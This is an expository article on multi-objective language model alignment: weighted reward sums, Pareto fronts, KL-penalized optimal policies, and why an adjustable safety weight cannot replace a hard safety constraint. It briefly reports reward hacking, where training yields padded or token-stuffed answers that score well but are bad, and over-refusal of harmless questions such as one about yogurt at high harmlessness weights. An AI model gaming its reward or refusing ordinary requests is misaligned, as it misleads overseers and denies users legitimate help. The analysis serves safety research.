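# Reward weights, Pareto fronts and hard constraints in language model alignment

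## Objectives, weights and constraints

Multi-objective alignment means training a language model on several measures of quality at once, such as how helpful and how harmless its answers are. These measures can conflict. When someone asks for help with something dangerous, the most helpful answer is usually not the most harmless one. Developers have mostly settled such conflicts before training, so every user gets the same compromise. Since about 2023, a growing body of research has instead produced models that a user or company can adjust after training by changing a few numbers that set how much each quality counts. This is convenient, but if harmlessness is one of the adjustable qualities, someone can lower the priority the model gives it.

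### Training from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people's ability to pick the better of two answers, because nobody can write a formula for a helpful one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they use the first model to generate answers to many prompts, score the answers with the reward model, and adjust the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

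A reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). In the most common version, the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When a reward model predicts choices from the gap between two answers' scores, a gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 2 means the higher-scoring answer should be chosen about 88% of the time. Adding 100 to every score changes none of these predictions. This doesn't matter for ranking answers, but it does matter for requiring a minimum score, because a score of 5 has no meaning by itself.

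The reward model is also only a stand-in for human judgment, and training that pushes hard on it produces answers that score well and are bad. Lambert's examples include wordy, confident padding and rare tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) repeated because they happen to raise the score. The usual protection is to keep the model close to where it started. That starting point is the reference model, most often the instruction-following model from the first step, and training maximizes

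average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible answer, and π₀ is the reference model. The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from π, of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x). It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows when π often produces answers that the reference model would hardly ever give. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model but leaves less room to raise the reward. The best policy for this objective has a closed form, so one can calculate how changing the weights affects behavior. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty as of 2026.

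### Several rewards and one front

Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness each have a reward model. Training still needs one number to maximize, and the typical way to get it, which *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) states for language models, is a weighted sum:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

The preference weights w₁ to wₖ are non-negative and sum to one. Combining the objectives in a sum with these weights is called linear scalarization. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) compares the weights to the market prices of different minerals from one mine, with each weight giving the value of one more unit of its objective. The safety weight is the weight on the objective that is supposed to be non-negotiable, which here is harmlessness.

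Take four imaginary policies, each with an average score out of ten on both objectives.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | On the Pareto front? | Harmlessness at least 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | yes | no |
| B | 7 | 6 | yes | yes |
| C | 3 | 9 | yes | yes |
| D | 5 | 5 | no | yes |

With a safety weight of 0.2, policy A has the highest weighted sum, 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, against 6.8 for B. B has the highest sum at a safety weight of 0.5, with 6.5, and C has the highest at 0.8, with 7.8. Policy D never has the highest sum, because B scores higher on both objectives. One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one, so B Pareto-dominates D. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates, here A, B and C.

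Varying the weights does not always find every policy on the front. If B scored 5.5 on helpfulness and 5 on harmlessness, it would still be on the front because no other policy in the table would dominate it. But B would not be the best policy under any choice of weights, so as a user slowly raised the safety weight, the selected policy would switch directly from A to C. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine owner who wants the site that yields some of both minerals, even though a more specialized site may be worth more at every set of prices.

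Lee, Cho and Park (2026) note in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that when an objective has a weight of exactly zero, training can end at a policy where that objective could still improve without worsening the others. A model trained with a safety weight of zero may therefore be less harmless than it could be without being any more helpful.

### Why anyone wants an adjustable model

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, argued that no single model can suit everyone. People differ about politics, aesthetics and how assistants should behave. Some researchers have aimed for harmless answers, for example, while others asked for helpful, non-evasive ones. Fixing a compromise before training leaves that choice to the engineers and hides it from everyone else. Years earlier, Roijers and colleagues had given a more practical reason not to pick weights in advance. Doing so means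 weighing hypothetical trade-offs, which people find much harder than choosing among real alternatives they can inspect.

The direct way to offer alternatives is to train a separate model for every weighting. With weights in steps of one tenth, two objectives need 11 models and three need 66. A coarser grid is risky because, as Rame and colleagues point out, a small change in preferences can change the best model a great deal. Lee and colleagues trained one adjustable model in 8.95 hours of GPU time, about a tenth of the time needed to train one model per preference in the same comparison. These experiments were small, so the ratio is more informative than the number of hours.

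Methods that need less compute fall into three families. The first trains a separate copy of the model, called an expert, on each objective alone and then mixes the experts, as rewarded soups do by averaging their parameters. The second writes target scores into the prompt, so that a user can ask for an answer with, say, a high harmlessness score and a middling helpfulness score. The third trains a weight-conditioned policy, a single model that receives the preference weights as input and adapts its answers to them. Lee and colleagues put the weights in plain words at the start of the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." In all three families, a *setting* is one choice of the numbers the user controls, whether they are preference weights, mixing coefficients or target scores.

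### Objectives that are not for trade

Adding rewards together assumes that enough of one quality makes up for a lack of another. This is often reasonable, as when a reader accepts a longer answer in return for more detail. In *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhou, Chen and He (2026) accept weighted sums only where the objectives are measurable, comparable, stable across contexts and legitimately open to trade. Privacy is one of their exceptions, because an answer that leaks someone's private data is unacceptable even if it is helpful. An objective like privacy needs a constraint, which requires its score to stay at or above a fixed threshold however much the other objectives gain. Objectives that remain open to trade are called soft objectives.

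Developers use both trade-offs and hard constraints. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, asks Claude to weigh most potential harms against the benefits of helping. It also sets "hard constraints" that prohibit a few especially high-stakes behaviors, but warns that rigid rules can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. Zhou and colleagues go further, arguing that an objective may be soft in one context and a constraint in another, so part of the difficulty is recognizing which case applies. Methods for adjustable models generally assume this has already been decided.

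A constraint changes how policies rank. Roijers and colleagues treat constraints strictly, ranking any policy that violates one below every policy that meets them all, however well it does on everything else. If the harmlessness threshold in the table is 5, policy A drops to last place, below D, although A is on the Pareto front and D is not. B is the most helpful policy that meets the constraint.

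So a policy can be Pareto optimal and still be unacceptable. A is on the front because no other policy offers more harmlessness without giving up some helpfulness, regardless of how harmless A itself is. Papers on adjustable models often report how good a front their method achieves, but even an excellent front can have an unacceptable policy like A at one end.

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) treats safety as a threshold to reach, in contrast to methods that push a model toward ever more conservative behavior. In its tests, the share of answers that GPT-4 judged safe leveled off at about 90% once the safety score passed the threshold. This is a fair argument against pursuing ever higher scores. However, about one answer in ten passed the threshold on the learned score and was still judged unsafe, so the threshold's usefulness depends on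 the accuracy of the reward model.

The threshold also needs a scale with a fixed zero, which comparing pairs of answers does not provide. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe a way to set it in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Annotators choose between answers and also label each one as safe or unsafe, and the model that scores harm learns to place the boundary between the two labels at zero.

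### What "stays above the threshold" can mean

A careful developer would want a guarantee that an adjustable model's safety objective stays at or above its threshold at every permitted setting. The developer can pursue this by forbidding the settings that fail or by training the model so that no setting fails.

The words "stays at or above" are looser than they look. Write s(x, y) for the safety score of response y to prompt x, and τ for the threshold. Then the requirement could be any of these:

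- on average over prompts: the mean of s(x, y), over all prompts and the model's responses to them, is at least τ;
- on each prompt: for every x, the mean of s(x, y) over the model's responses to that prompt is at least τ;
- on each response: s(x, y) is at least τ for every prompt and every response the model may give.

A model that passes on every response also passes on every prompt, and one that passes on every prompt also passes on average. The reverse is not true in either case. The scores in the table are averages, so policy B, which averages 6 for harmlessness, might well score 1 on some prompts.

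Peng and colleagues give an example with two prompts. They score harm, but the signs are reversed here so that higher scores mean safer answers. One answer scores +10 and the other −5, with the threshold at zero. The average is 2.5, which passes even though the second answer is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation" and also found it in a real model, whose average met the threshold while nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make the model safer, which makes sense because it already met that constraint. Training that penalized each unsafe answer did reduce the number of unsafe answers.

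Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023 and on which much later work builds, nevertheless constrains the average rather than each response. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explicitly does the same. It argues that a rule for every sample would have to control the worst case over all possible responses, which makes training brittle. Peng and colleagues partly agree. They call finding a model that is safe on every response extremely hard, "if not impossible", and claim only that their own method improves safety on nearly all prompts.

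*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) constrains the probability of a refusal on each prompt. That probability must be above one threshold for every harmful prompt and below another for every harmless one, since a useless model that refuses everything would meet the first requirement. The constraints apply to probabilities, so if the refusal threshold were 0.95, a model could meet it and still fail to refuse in up to one response in twenty to a harmful prompt. The framework can also relax the constraint on difficult prompts, with a penalty that the developer sets, so some prompts may not meet the original threshold.

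Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, set a strict safety constraint, aiming for safe responses with a probability approaching one. They steer each response as the model generates it, without changing the model's parameters, and track how well the response meets the constraint so far.

Including a constraint in the training objective does not establish that the trained model meets it, even on average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) raises this problem with Safe RLHF and instead uses methods whose probabilistic guarantees rest on statistical tests of the trained model. An adjustable model needs more testing, because passing at one setting is not evidence that it will pass at another.

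## How a safety weight changes what the model does

The best policy under a KL penalty has an exact formula. The formula gives the probability of every answer at every setting, so it shows how much protection a safety weight provides. Training on a weighted sum is meant to produce this policy, but trained models only approximate it.

### The best policy for given weights

Take one prompt x, fix the preference weights, and write r_w(x, y) for the weighted sum of an answer's rewards. Training looks for the policy π with the highest average r_w after subtracting β · KL(π ‖ π₀). If a policy could give any probability to any answer, the best one would be

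π_w(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r_w(x, y) / β ) / Z_w(x)

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability the reference model assigns to answer y. The exponential is a positive factor that grows with the answer's weighted reward, and it grows faster when β is smaller. Z_w(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp(r_w(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves the formula in a few lines. In the notation used here, the training objective for any policy π can be rearranged as

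average of r_w − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · log Z_w(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_w)

The first term on the right is the same for every π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π_w. So π_w is the only best policy.

Nobody can compute Z_w(x) for a real model, because it would mean going through every possible answer. It cancels, though, when one compares two answers a and b to the same prompt:

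log( π_w(a|x) / π_w(b|x) ) = log( π₀(a|x) / π₀(b|x) ) + ( r_w(x, a) − r_w(x, b) ) / β

The left side is the log-odds of a against b, which is zero when the two are equally likely. The log-odds start at their value under the reference model and shift by the difference in weighted reward, divided by β.

A very large penalty weight β leaves the reference model unchanged. With no penalty, the best policy maximizes reward among the answers that the reference model can produce, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) points out that a policy trained with a small penalty concentrates on the answers that are best for the chosen reward weights, which makes it a poor policy for anyone with different weights.

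The formula also connects separately trained experts to a single weighted objective. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that if each expert is the exact optimum for its own reward, with the same β and reference model, then raising each expert's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplying them together and normalizing gives π_w. An expert with a weight of zero contributes a factor of one, so it has no influence.

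Real training falls short of this ideal. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, derive the same formula but warn that a neural network may be unable to represent the exact optimum. The calculations below assume that optimum, so a trained model's results may be somewhat better or worse.

### Two answers and two prompts

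Suppose a dangerous request has only two possible answers, and the reference model finds them equally likely. The harmful answer scores 1 on helpfulness and 0 on safety, and the refusal scores 0 and 1. Let w be the safety weight, so that helpfulness has weight 1 − w, and let β be 0.1. The harmful answer then has a weighted reward of 1 − w and the refusal has w, which gives

log-odds of harm = (1 − 2w) / 0.1

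At a safety weight of w = 0.2, the log-odds of the harmful answer are 6, and the model gives that answer 99.75% of the time. At w = 0.8, the log-odds are −6, and the model gives it 0.25% of the time. If the developer will accept the harmful answer at most 1% of the time, the log-odds must be no higher than about −4.6, which requires a safety weight of at least about 0.73.

Suppose a second prompt is identical except that its harmful answer scores 3 on helpfulness, perhaps because it is more detailed. The log-odds of harm are then (3 − 4w)/0.1.

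| Safety weight | Harmful answer, first prompt | Harmful answer, second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.995% | almost 100% |
| 0.2 | 99.75% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.995% |
| 0.73 | 1% | 69% |
| 0.8 | 0.25% | 12% |
| 0.865 | 0.07% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.005% |

With the weight that just meets the limit on the first prompt, the model gives the harmful answer to the second prompt 69% of the time. Meeting the limit there takes a weight of about 0.865, and it would take about 0.95 if the harmful answer scored 10 on helpfulness. If the harmful answer scores H on helpfulness, the required weight is (H + 0.46)/(H + 1), which approaches one as H grows. Unless helpfulness scores are capped, no weight below one is high enough for every prompt. This is a first reason to doubt that a well-chosen fixed weight can replace a constraint.

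The required weight also depends on β. If β is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the first prompt needs a safety weight of 0.96 to meet the 1% limit. If β is 0.3, no weight meets it, because even a weight of one leaves harm at about 3.4%. The KL penalty keeps the model near a reference model that complies half the time, and the safety reward is too small to move it far enough away. A safer reference model would lower the required weight. If it complied only 1% of the time, a safety weight of 0.5 would be enough on the first prompt for any β, because the two answers' weighted rewards would be equal and training wouldn't change their odds.

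Even with all the weight on safety, the harmful answer keeps a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The exponential in the formula is never zero, so any answer that the reference model can give remains possible at every setting. Li and colleagues assume that the reference model gives every answer some positive probability, because language models give positive probability to every token they can choose. If the weighted reward always lies between −R and R, an answer's probability can't fall below its reference probability times exp(−2R/β). No weight can therefore guarantee that the model never gives an unsafe response, unless the reference model could never give one. A filter, which is a different mechanism from a weight, can bring an answer's probability to zero by removing it from the available choices.

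### When the safety weight is zero

Many adjustable models let the user choose any weights that add up to one, including a safety weight of zero. At that setting, the safety reward drops out of r_w, and therefore out of both the exponential and Z_w(x). The resulting policy is exactly the one that training would have aimed for without a safety reward.

If a constraint holds at every safety weight in a range that includes zero, it must hold at zero, where the best policy is one trained with no regard to safety. So the constraint can hold throughout the range only if such a policy already meets it. This is true whether the threshold applies to the average over prompts, to each prompt or to each response, and no improvement in the training algorithm can change this. A real model may be safer at zero than the formula predicts, but then its behavior doesn't match the weight, and better training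 would remove the extra safety.

With two soft objectives, such as helpfulness and humor, each way of dividing the weight between them gives a different setting with a safety weight of zero, and the constraint has to hold at all of them. Forbidding only the exact value zero would not help either. The formula changes smoothly with the weights, so if the policy falls clearly short of the threshold at zero, it also falls short at sufficiently small positive safety weights. On the first prompt in the table, the policy exceeds the 1% limit at every safety weight up to 0.73, so a minimum safety weight would have to be well above zero to work.

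A policy trained with no regard to safety might still be safe, if the most helpful answers were usually safe ones too. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a way to tell. They studied why training on human preferences can make a model more inclined to agree with a user's false beliefs, but their result covers any measurable property of an answer. Applied to safety, it becomes

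(average r_safe under π_w) − (average r_safe under π₀) = Cov₀( r_safe, exp(r_w/β) ) / Z_w(x)

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. The subscript means the answers come from the reference model. With two objectives and a safety weight of zero, r_w is the helpfulness reward, so training makes the model less safe exactly when the answers with the highest helpfulness reward tend to be less safe.

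The exponential gives great influence to a few answers with very high rewards, so, as Shapira and colleagues point out, the direction of the change can reverse as the KL penalty gets weaker. Light training might make a model safer on some prompt while heavier training on the same reward makes it less safe.

They also note that the change is small when the reference model almost always behaves the same way. This helps somewhat if the reference model seldom gives harmful answers, but not much when β is small. If the reference model gave the harmful answer to the first prompt 1% of the time, training with a safety weight of zero would raise this to 99.6%. If it gave that answer one time in a million, the trained model would still give it about 2% of the time.

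For common reward models, the covariance between the harmlessness and helpfulness rewards is probably negative. Lee and colleagues scored answers from a model before any reward training and found that the two rewards ranked only about 26% of answer pairs in the same order. The rank correlation was about −0.65 on both of their conversation datasets. In one of their examples, a user asks which animals can be hunted for fun. With a harmlessness weight of 0, the trained model lists game animals. At 0.5 it adds advice about licenses and local law, and at 1 it refuses. The request is mild, and it is debatable whether refusing it is an improvement, but the model clearly responds to the weight as the formula predicts.

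A small positive weight may not make the model any safer than it was before training. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, show that a small training step changes an objective's average score in proportion to the covariance between its reward and the weighted reward. For safety, with one other objective, that covariance is

w · Var(r_safe) + (1 − w) · Cov(r_safe, r_help)

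where Var is the variance, the covariance of a quantity with itself. If the two rewards have equal spread and a correlation of −0.65, the sum is negative until w reaches about 0.39. Below that weight, training would start by making the model less safe, even though safety is part of what it is training on.

Lu and Jiang also tested how well covariances predict what happens in practice, mostly with objectives other than safety. In one instruction-following test, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the weighted reward on 42% of the training prompts. Helpfulness ended slightly below its starting value, while the model got better at following explicit requirements. In a mathematics test, however, accuracy rose to 0.50 and then fell to 0.36, although almost no prompt had a negative covariance. The covariance result describes a single training step, so it may not predict the outcome of many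 steps. Checking the covariance's sign at the start of training is useful but can't replace testing the finished model.

### When more weight means more safety

In the table, harm falls steadily as the safety weight rises. This always happens when there is no KL penalty.

To see why, take the best policies at a lower safety weight w and a higher one w′. Let H and S be the average helpfulness and safety scores of the first policy, and H′ and S′ those of the second. Each is the best policy at its own weight, so

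(1 − w)H + wS ≥ (1 − w)H′ + wS′

(1 − w′)H′ + w′S′ ≥ (1 − w′)H + w′S

Adding the two lines and simplifying gives S′ − H′ ≥ S − H, so safety minus helpfulness cannot decrease as the safety weight rises. Safety itself cannot decrease either. If it did, helpfulness would fall by at least as much, and the first policy would beat the second on both objectives, so the second could not be the best at any weight.

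Similar results are known outside language models. *Structure-Aware Stochastic Control for Transmission Scheduling* (2010), which is about deciding when a device should send data, relies on a proof that the long-run transmission cost never rises when the weight on that cost increases.

A KL penalty adds a term to each side of the two inequalities for the distance from the reference model. Adding the inequalities cancels these terms, so the gap between safety and helpfulness still cannot shrink. But the second half of the argument fails, because a policy can now be worse on both objectives and still be the best at its weight by staying closer to the reference model.

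The formula for π_w shows when this happens. Raising w slightly adds a little of r_safe − r_help to each answer's weighted reward, which makes answers with a large difference more likely. For one prompt, the rate at which the average safety score changes with w is

Cov( r_safe, r_safe − r_help ) / β

with answers drawn from the current policy π_w. This is an instance of a standard identity, which *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses to study how training on an imperfect score can go wrong. The covariance equals Var(r_safe) − Cov(r_safe, r_help), so it is negative when the two rewards move together strongly enough that their covariance is larger than the variance of the safety reward. The gap itself changes at the rate Var(r_safe − r_help)/β, which is never negative.

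Raising the safety weight can lower the average safety score. Suppose a medical question has a careful answer that scores 3 on helpfulness and 1 on safety, and a vague answer that scores 0 on both. Let β be 1 and let the reference model find the two answers equally likely. With a safety weight of w, the log-odds of the careful answer are 3 − 2w, so the model gives it 95% of the time at a weight of zero but only 73% of the time at a weight of one. This happens because the careful answer's lead is larger on helpfulness than on safety, so moving weight to safety reduces its total advantage. The average safety score drops from 0.95 to 0.73. If the threshold were 0.9, the model would meet the constraint at a weight of zero but fail at every weight above about 0.40. Meeting a constraint at zero is therefore necessary but not sufficient for meeting it at every weight.

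The drop occurs because the weights must add up to one, so raising the safety weight lowers the helpfulness weight. In Li and colleagues' setup, only the weights on the soft objectives add up to one. The safety reward is multiplied separately by a Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty for violating the constraint. Raising this multiplier while holding the other weights fixed changes the average safety score at the rate Var(r_safe)/β, which cannot be negative.

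In most of the conversation datasets that Lee and colleagues tested, unlike in the medical example, helpfulness and harmlessness have a negative covariance, so more safety weight raises the safety score. But their correlations are for whole datasets, and both rewards ranked about a quarter of answer pairs in the same order, so more safety weight could still lower the safety score on individual prompts.

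A higher safety weight can also lead a model to refuse harmless questions. On one dataset, models with a high harmlessness weight refused several, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but a different harmlessness reward model penalized them. By the second model's scores, raising the harmlessness weight made the answers worse on harmlessness as well as helpfulness. A finding that safety scores rise with the safety weight therefore applies only to the reward used in training.

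### What Pareto stationarity certifies

Some methods choose the weights automatically instead of asking the user for them. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) proposes one called PAMA and proves that it converges to a Pareto stationary point. An objective can still be neglected at such a point.

The idea behind PAMA comes from an older gradient method. Each objective has a loss, which training tries to lower, and a gradient, which describes how the loss responds to small changes in the model's parameters. At each step, the method looks for non-negative weights that add up to one and make the weighted sum of the gradients as short as possible. If the shortest sum isn't zero, a small enough step in the opposite direction lowers every loss. If it is zero, no such direction exists and the method stops.

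Comparing full gradients takes too much computation for a model with billions of parameters. PAMA instead minimizes an upper bound that depends only on each objective's advantage, which is how much better an answer scored than expected. This bound has a closed-form minimum, so the extra computation grows with the number of objectives and not with the size of the model. PAMA also replaces negative advantages with zero, which makes training more stable but removes the signal that makes bad answers less likely.

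By He and Maghsudi's definition, a model is Pareto stationary if there are weights c₁ to cₖ, non-negative and adding up to one, such that

c₁∇L₁ + c₂∇L₂ + … + cₖ∇Lₖ = 0

where ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of the loss for objective i. Neither a score nor a threshold appears anywhere in this condition. It concerns only how the losses would change nearby, so it can hold at any level of safety.

For the first prompt in the table, let p be the probability of the harmful answer. Average helpfulness is then p and average safety is 1 − p. Any change that raises one lowers the other by the same amount, so the two gradients always cancel when each has a weight of one half. Every policy is therefore Pareto stationary on this prompt, including one that gives the harmful answer 99.75% of the time. Every policy is also Pareto optimal, so even a stronger theorem proving Pareto optimality would not rule out that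 harmful policy.

The definition also allows some of the weights to be zero. If all the weight is on helpfulness, only the gradient for helpfulness has to be zero. A model trained on helpfulness alone until it stops improving is therefore stationary, whatever its safety score, even if safety could still improve without reducing helpfulness. He and Maghsudi describe a stationary point as one where no objective can improve without another getting worse, but that is the definition of Pareto optimality. They say elsewhere that stationarity is only a necessary condition for Pareto optimality.

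Their own results show how little the theorem determines. They trained LLaMA-2, a model with 7 billion parameters, to give answers that were both harmless and long. These were the average test scores:

| Method | Harmlessness | Length |
|---|---|---|
| PAMA | 0.44 | 3.14 |
| Fixed weighted sum | −0.13 | 5.35 |
| MGDA-UB, an earlier gradient method | −0.28 | 9.08 |

PAMA's model had the highest harmlessness score and the shortest answers. None of the three models Pareto-dominates another, so choosing PAMA's means judging that harmlessness matters more than length, which doesn't follow from the theorem. Each method had only one training run. The harmlessness scores come from a reward model without a meaningful zero, so a score of 0.44 doesn't establish that the model is safe enough.

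PAMA did worse in a later test, when Lu and Jiang trained two small models to give accurate, concise and clear answers to mathematics problems. It failed to learn on both models. Its update rule may be part of the reason. PAMA sets every negative advantage to zero, and the rule, applied to one answer at a time, gives an update of zero whenever any objective has an advantage of zero. An answer would therefore be reinforced only if it were better than expected on every objective. On the first prompt in the table, neither answer is ever better than expected on both objectives, so a model trained this way would keep giving the harmful answer as often as the reference model does.

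## Why a fixed weight is not a constraint

A developer could object that a constraint is equivalent to a weight. On the first prompt in the table of harmful answers, a safety weight of 0.73 keeps harm at 1%, and a stricter limit only needs a larger weight. If every threshold had a weight that enforced it, developers could search for that weight instead of using a constraint.

With a KL penalty, there is often a weight that satisfies the constraint, but that weight changes whenever the reference model, the prompts or the other weights change. Some good compromises are also not optimal for any choice of weights.

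### The constraint and its price

Write H(π) for a policy's average helpfulness score, S(π) for its average safety score and τ for the safety threshold. The constrained problem is to

maximize H(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to S(π) ≥ τ

The standard approach replaces the constraint with a price. It uses a function called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = H(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + λ · ( S(π) − τ ), with λ ≥ 0

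The Lagrange multiplier λ is the penalty for each unit of safety below the threshold τ and the bonus for each unit above it. For any fixed λ, the term λτ is the same for every policy, so the threshold matters only for choosing λ and does not affect which policy is then best. The best policy is the one that maximizes a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on helpfulness and λ on safety.

Let d(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy achieves. If a policy meets the constraint, the last term of L is zero or positive, so d(λ) is an upper bound on the best value in the constrained problem. Some λ* gives the lowest such bound. If that bound equals the best value, the problem has *strong duality*, and the best constrained policy is also a best policy for the weighted sum at λ*.

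Concavity and Slater's condition together guarantee strong duality. Slater's condition requires some policy to satisfy the constraint by some margin. The problem is concave because, if one takes a weighted average of two policies' probabilities, the new policy's average scores are the same weighted average of theirs, and its KL divergence is no higher than the weighted average of theirs. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses this concavity to prove strong duality for Safe RLHF. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) extends the result to several safety constraints, each with its own multiplier.

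On the first prompt, a policy that always refuses has a safety score of 1. This exceeds a threshold of 0.75 by 0.25, so Slater's condition holds. If the threshold is 1, only that policy meets it, and no policy can exceed it, so the condition fails. No finite multiplier can enforce this threshold, because the best policy under a KL penalty always gives the harmful answer positive probability.

The amount of slack in the constraint also limits how large the multiplier λ* can be. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for any policy with slack, λ* is at most the policy's shortfall from the constrained optimum divided by its slack. With β at 0.1 and a threshold of 0.75, the policy that always refuses gives a bound of about 1.22, and the actual multiplier is about 1.11. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple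 Preference Oracles* (2026) describes how to check Slater's condition from data. A developer estimates a candidate policy's score, subtracts the threshold and an allowance for error, and checks whether the result is positive.

### The scalarization fallacy

Strong duality seems to prove the objection right, because one could find λ*, use it as the fixed weight when adding the rewards, and train as usual. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) call this reasoning the "scalarization fallacy" in *ReLOAD*, which studies constrained reinforcement learning. In that setting, an agent takes a series of actions and has to keep some average score within a limit, usually without a KL penalty.

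Suppose there is no KL penalty on the first prompt, and the developer will accept the harmful answer 25% of the time. (A real limit would be far lower, but the arithmetic is the same.) If the model gives the harmful answer with probability p, its weighted score at safety weight w is

(1 − w) · p + w · (1 − p) = w + (1 − 2w) · p

This is a straight line in p, so the best p is at one end. Below a weight of 0.5, the best policy always gives the harmful answer, and above 0.5 it always refuses. At exactly 0.5, every value of p has the same score. The constrained problem has a single solution, p = 0.25, but no weight makes it the only optimum. Strong duality holds here, with an optimal multiplier of λ* = 1, but all policies tie at that value, so knowing it doesn't help to find the right policy.

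*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three places. An agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two places and as much as possible at the third, where it can't stay for two steps in a row. Choosing at random between the two available moves at each step solves the problem. If the multipliers on the two time requirements are both below 1, the best policy spends half its time at the third place, which leaves too little for the other two. If either is above 1, the agent stays forever at the place with the higher multiplier. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same reward. Ding and colleagues have a similar case, in which the only optimal policy takes one action two thirds of the time and another one third.

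Moskovitz and colleagues note an exception for extreme thresholds, where one reward dominates and a weighted sum comes close to the right policy. This exception may apply to a developer who wants almost no harmful answers. On the first prompt, any weight above 0.5 eliminates harm.

Ties also matter less when there are many different prompts. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove that two neighboring corner policies on the front differ in only one state, so a policy between them needs to randomize only in that state. If each prompt is a state, a model could hit its average threshold by randomizing on a single prompt. Among thousands of prompts, skipping that randomization would barely change the average. The error is large only if many prompts switch at the same weight.

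### What the KL penalty repairs

A KL penalty removes the ties by giving each weight a single best policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that when the best policy at λ* is unique, it must be the constrained optimum.

On the first prompt with β = 0.1, the harmful answer becomes gradually less likely as the safety weight w rises. Lowering its probability to 25%, or log-odds of about −1.10, requires a w of about 0.555. If the reference model gives the harmful answer 9 to 1 odds, the log-odds start at 2.20, and reaching the same 25% requires a w of about 0.665.

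Finding the right multiplier is also easier than it looks. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) showed that d(λ) has an explicit formula and is convex. In the notation used here,

d(λ) = average over prompts of β · log Z_λ(x) − λτ

where Z_λ(x) is the normalizing sum from the closed-form policy, with a weight of 1 on helpfulness and λ on safety. The slope of d at λ is the best policy's average safety score minus τ. So d falls while the policy is below the threshold and rises once it is above. If the constraint matters at all, the lowest point is where the policy just meets it. If the policy is already safe enough at λ = 0, the multiplier stays at zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) relies on the same fact, that a search over all policies reduces to a search over one number.

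### The right weight does not stay right

The table lists the safety weight that holds harm to 25% in several variations of the first prompt. The last column gives the harm if the developer keeps the original weight.

| What changes | Weight needed for 25% harm | Harm at a weight of 0.555 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (β = 0.1, equal reference odds) | 0.555 | 25% |
| β rises to 0.2 | 0.610 | 37% |
| Reference model favors harm 9 to 1 | 0.665 | 75% |
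| Harmful answer scores 3 on helpfulness | 0.777 | 99.96% |
| User cares about humor, not helpfulness | 0.703 | 97% |

In the last row, the user has moved all the weight on helpfulness to humor, on which the harmful answer scores 2 and the refusal scores 0. Harm rises from 25% to 97%, even though the safety weight hasn't changed. This case matters most for an adjustable model, because its users are supposed to change the soft weights. A developer would need a different minimum safety weight for each way of dividing the remaining weight.

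A multiplier has no upper limit, so it can still work when β is too large for any preference weight to be enough. With β = 1 and equal reference odds, the maximum safety weight of one leaves harm at about 27%, but a multiplier of about 2.10 brings it to 25%.

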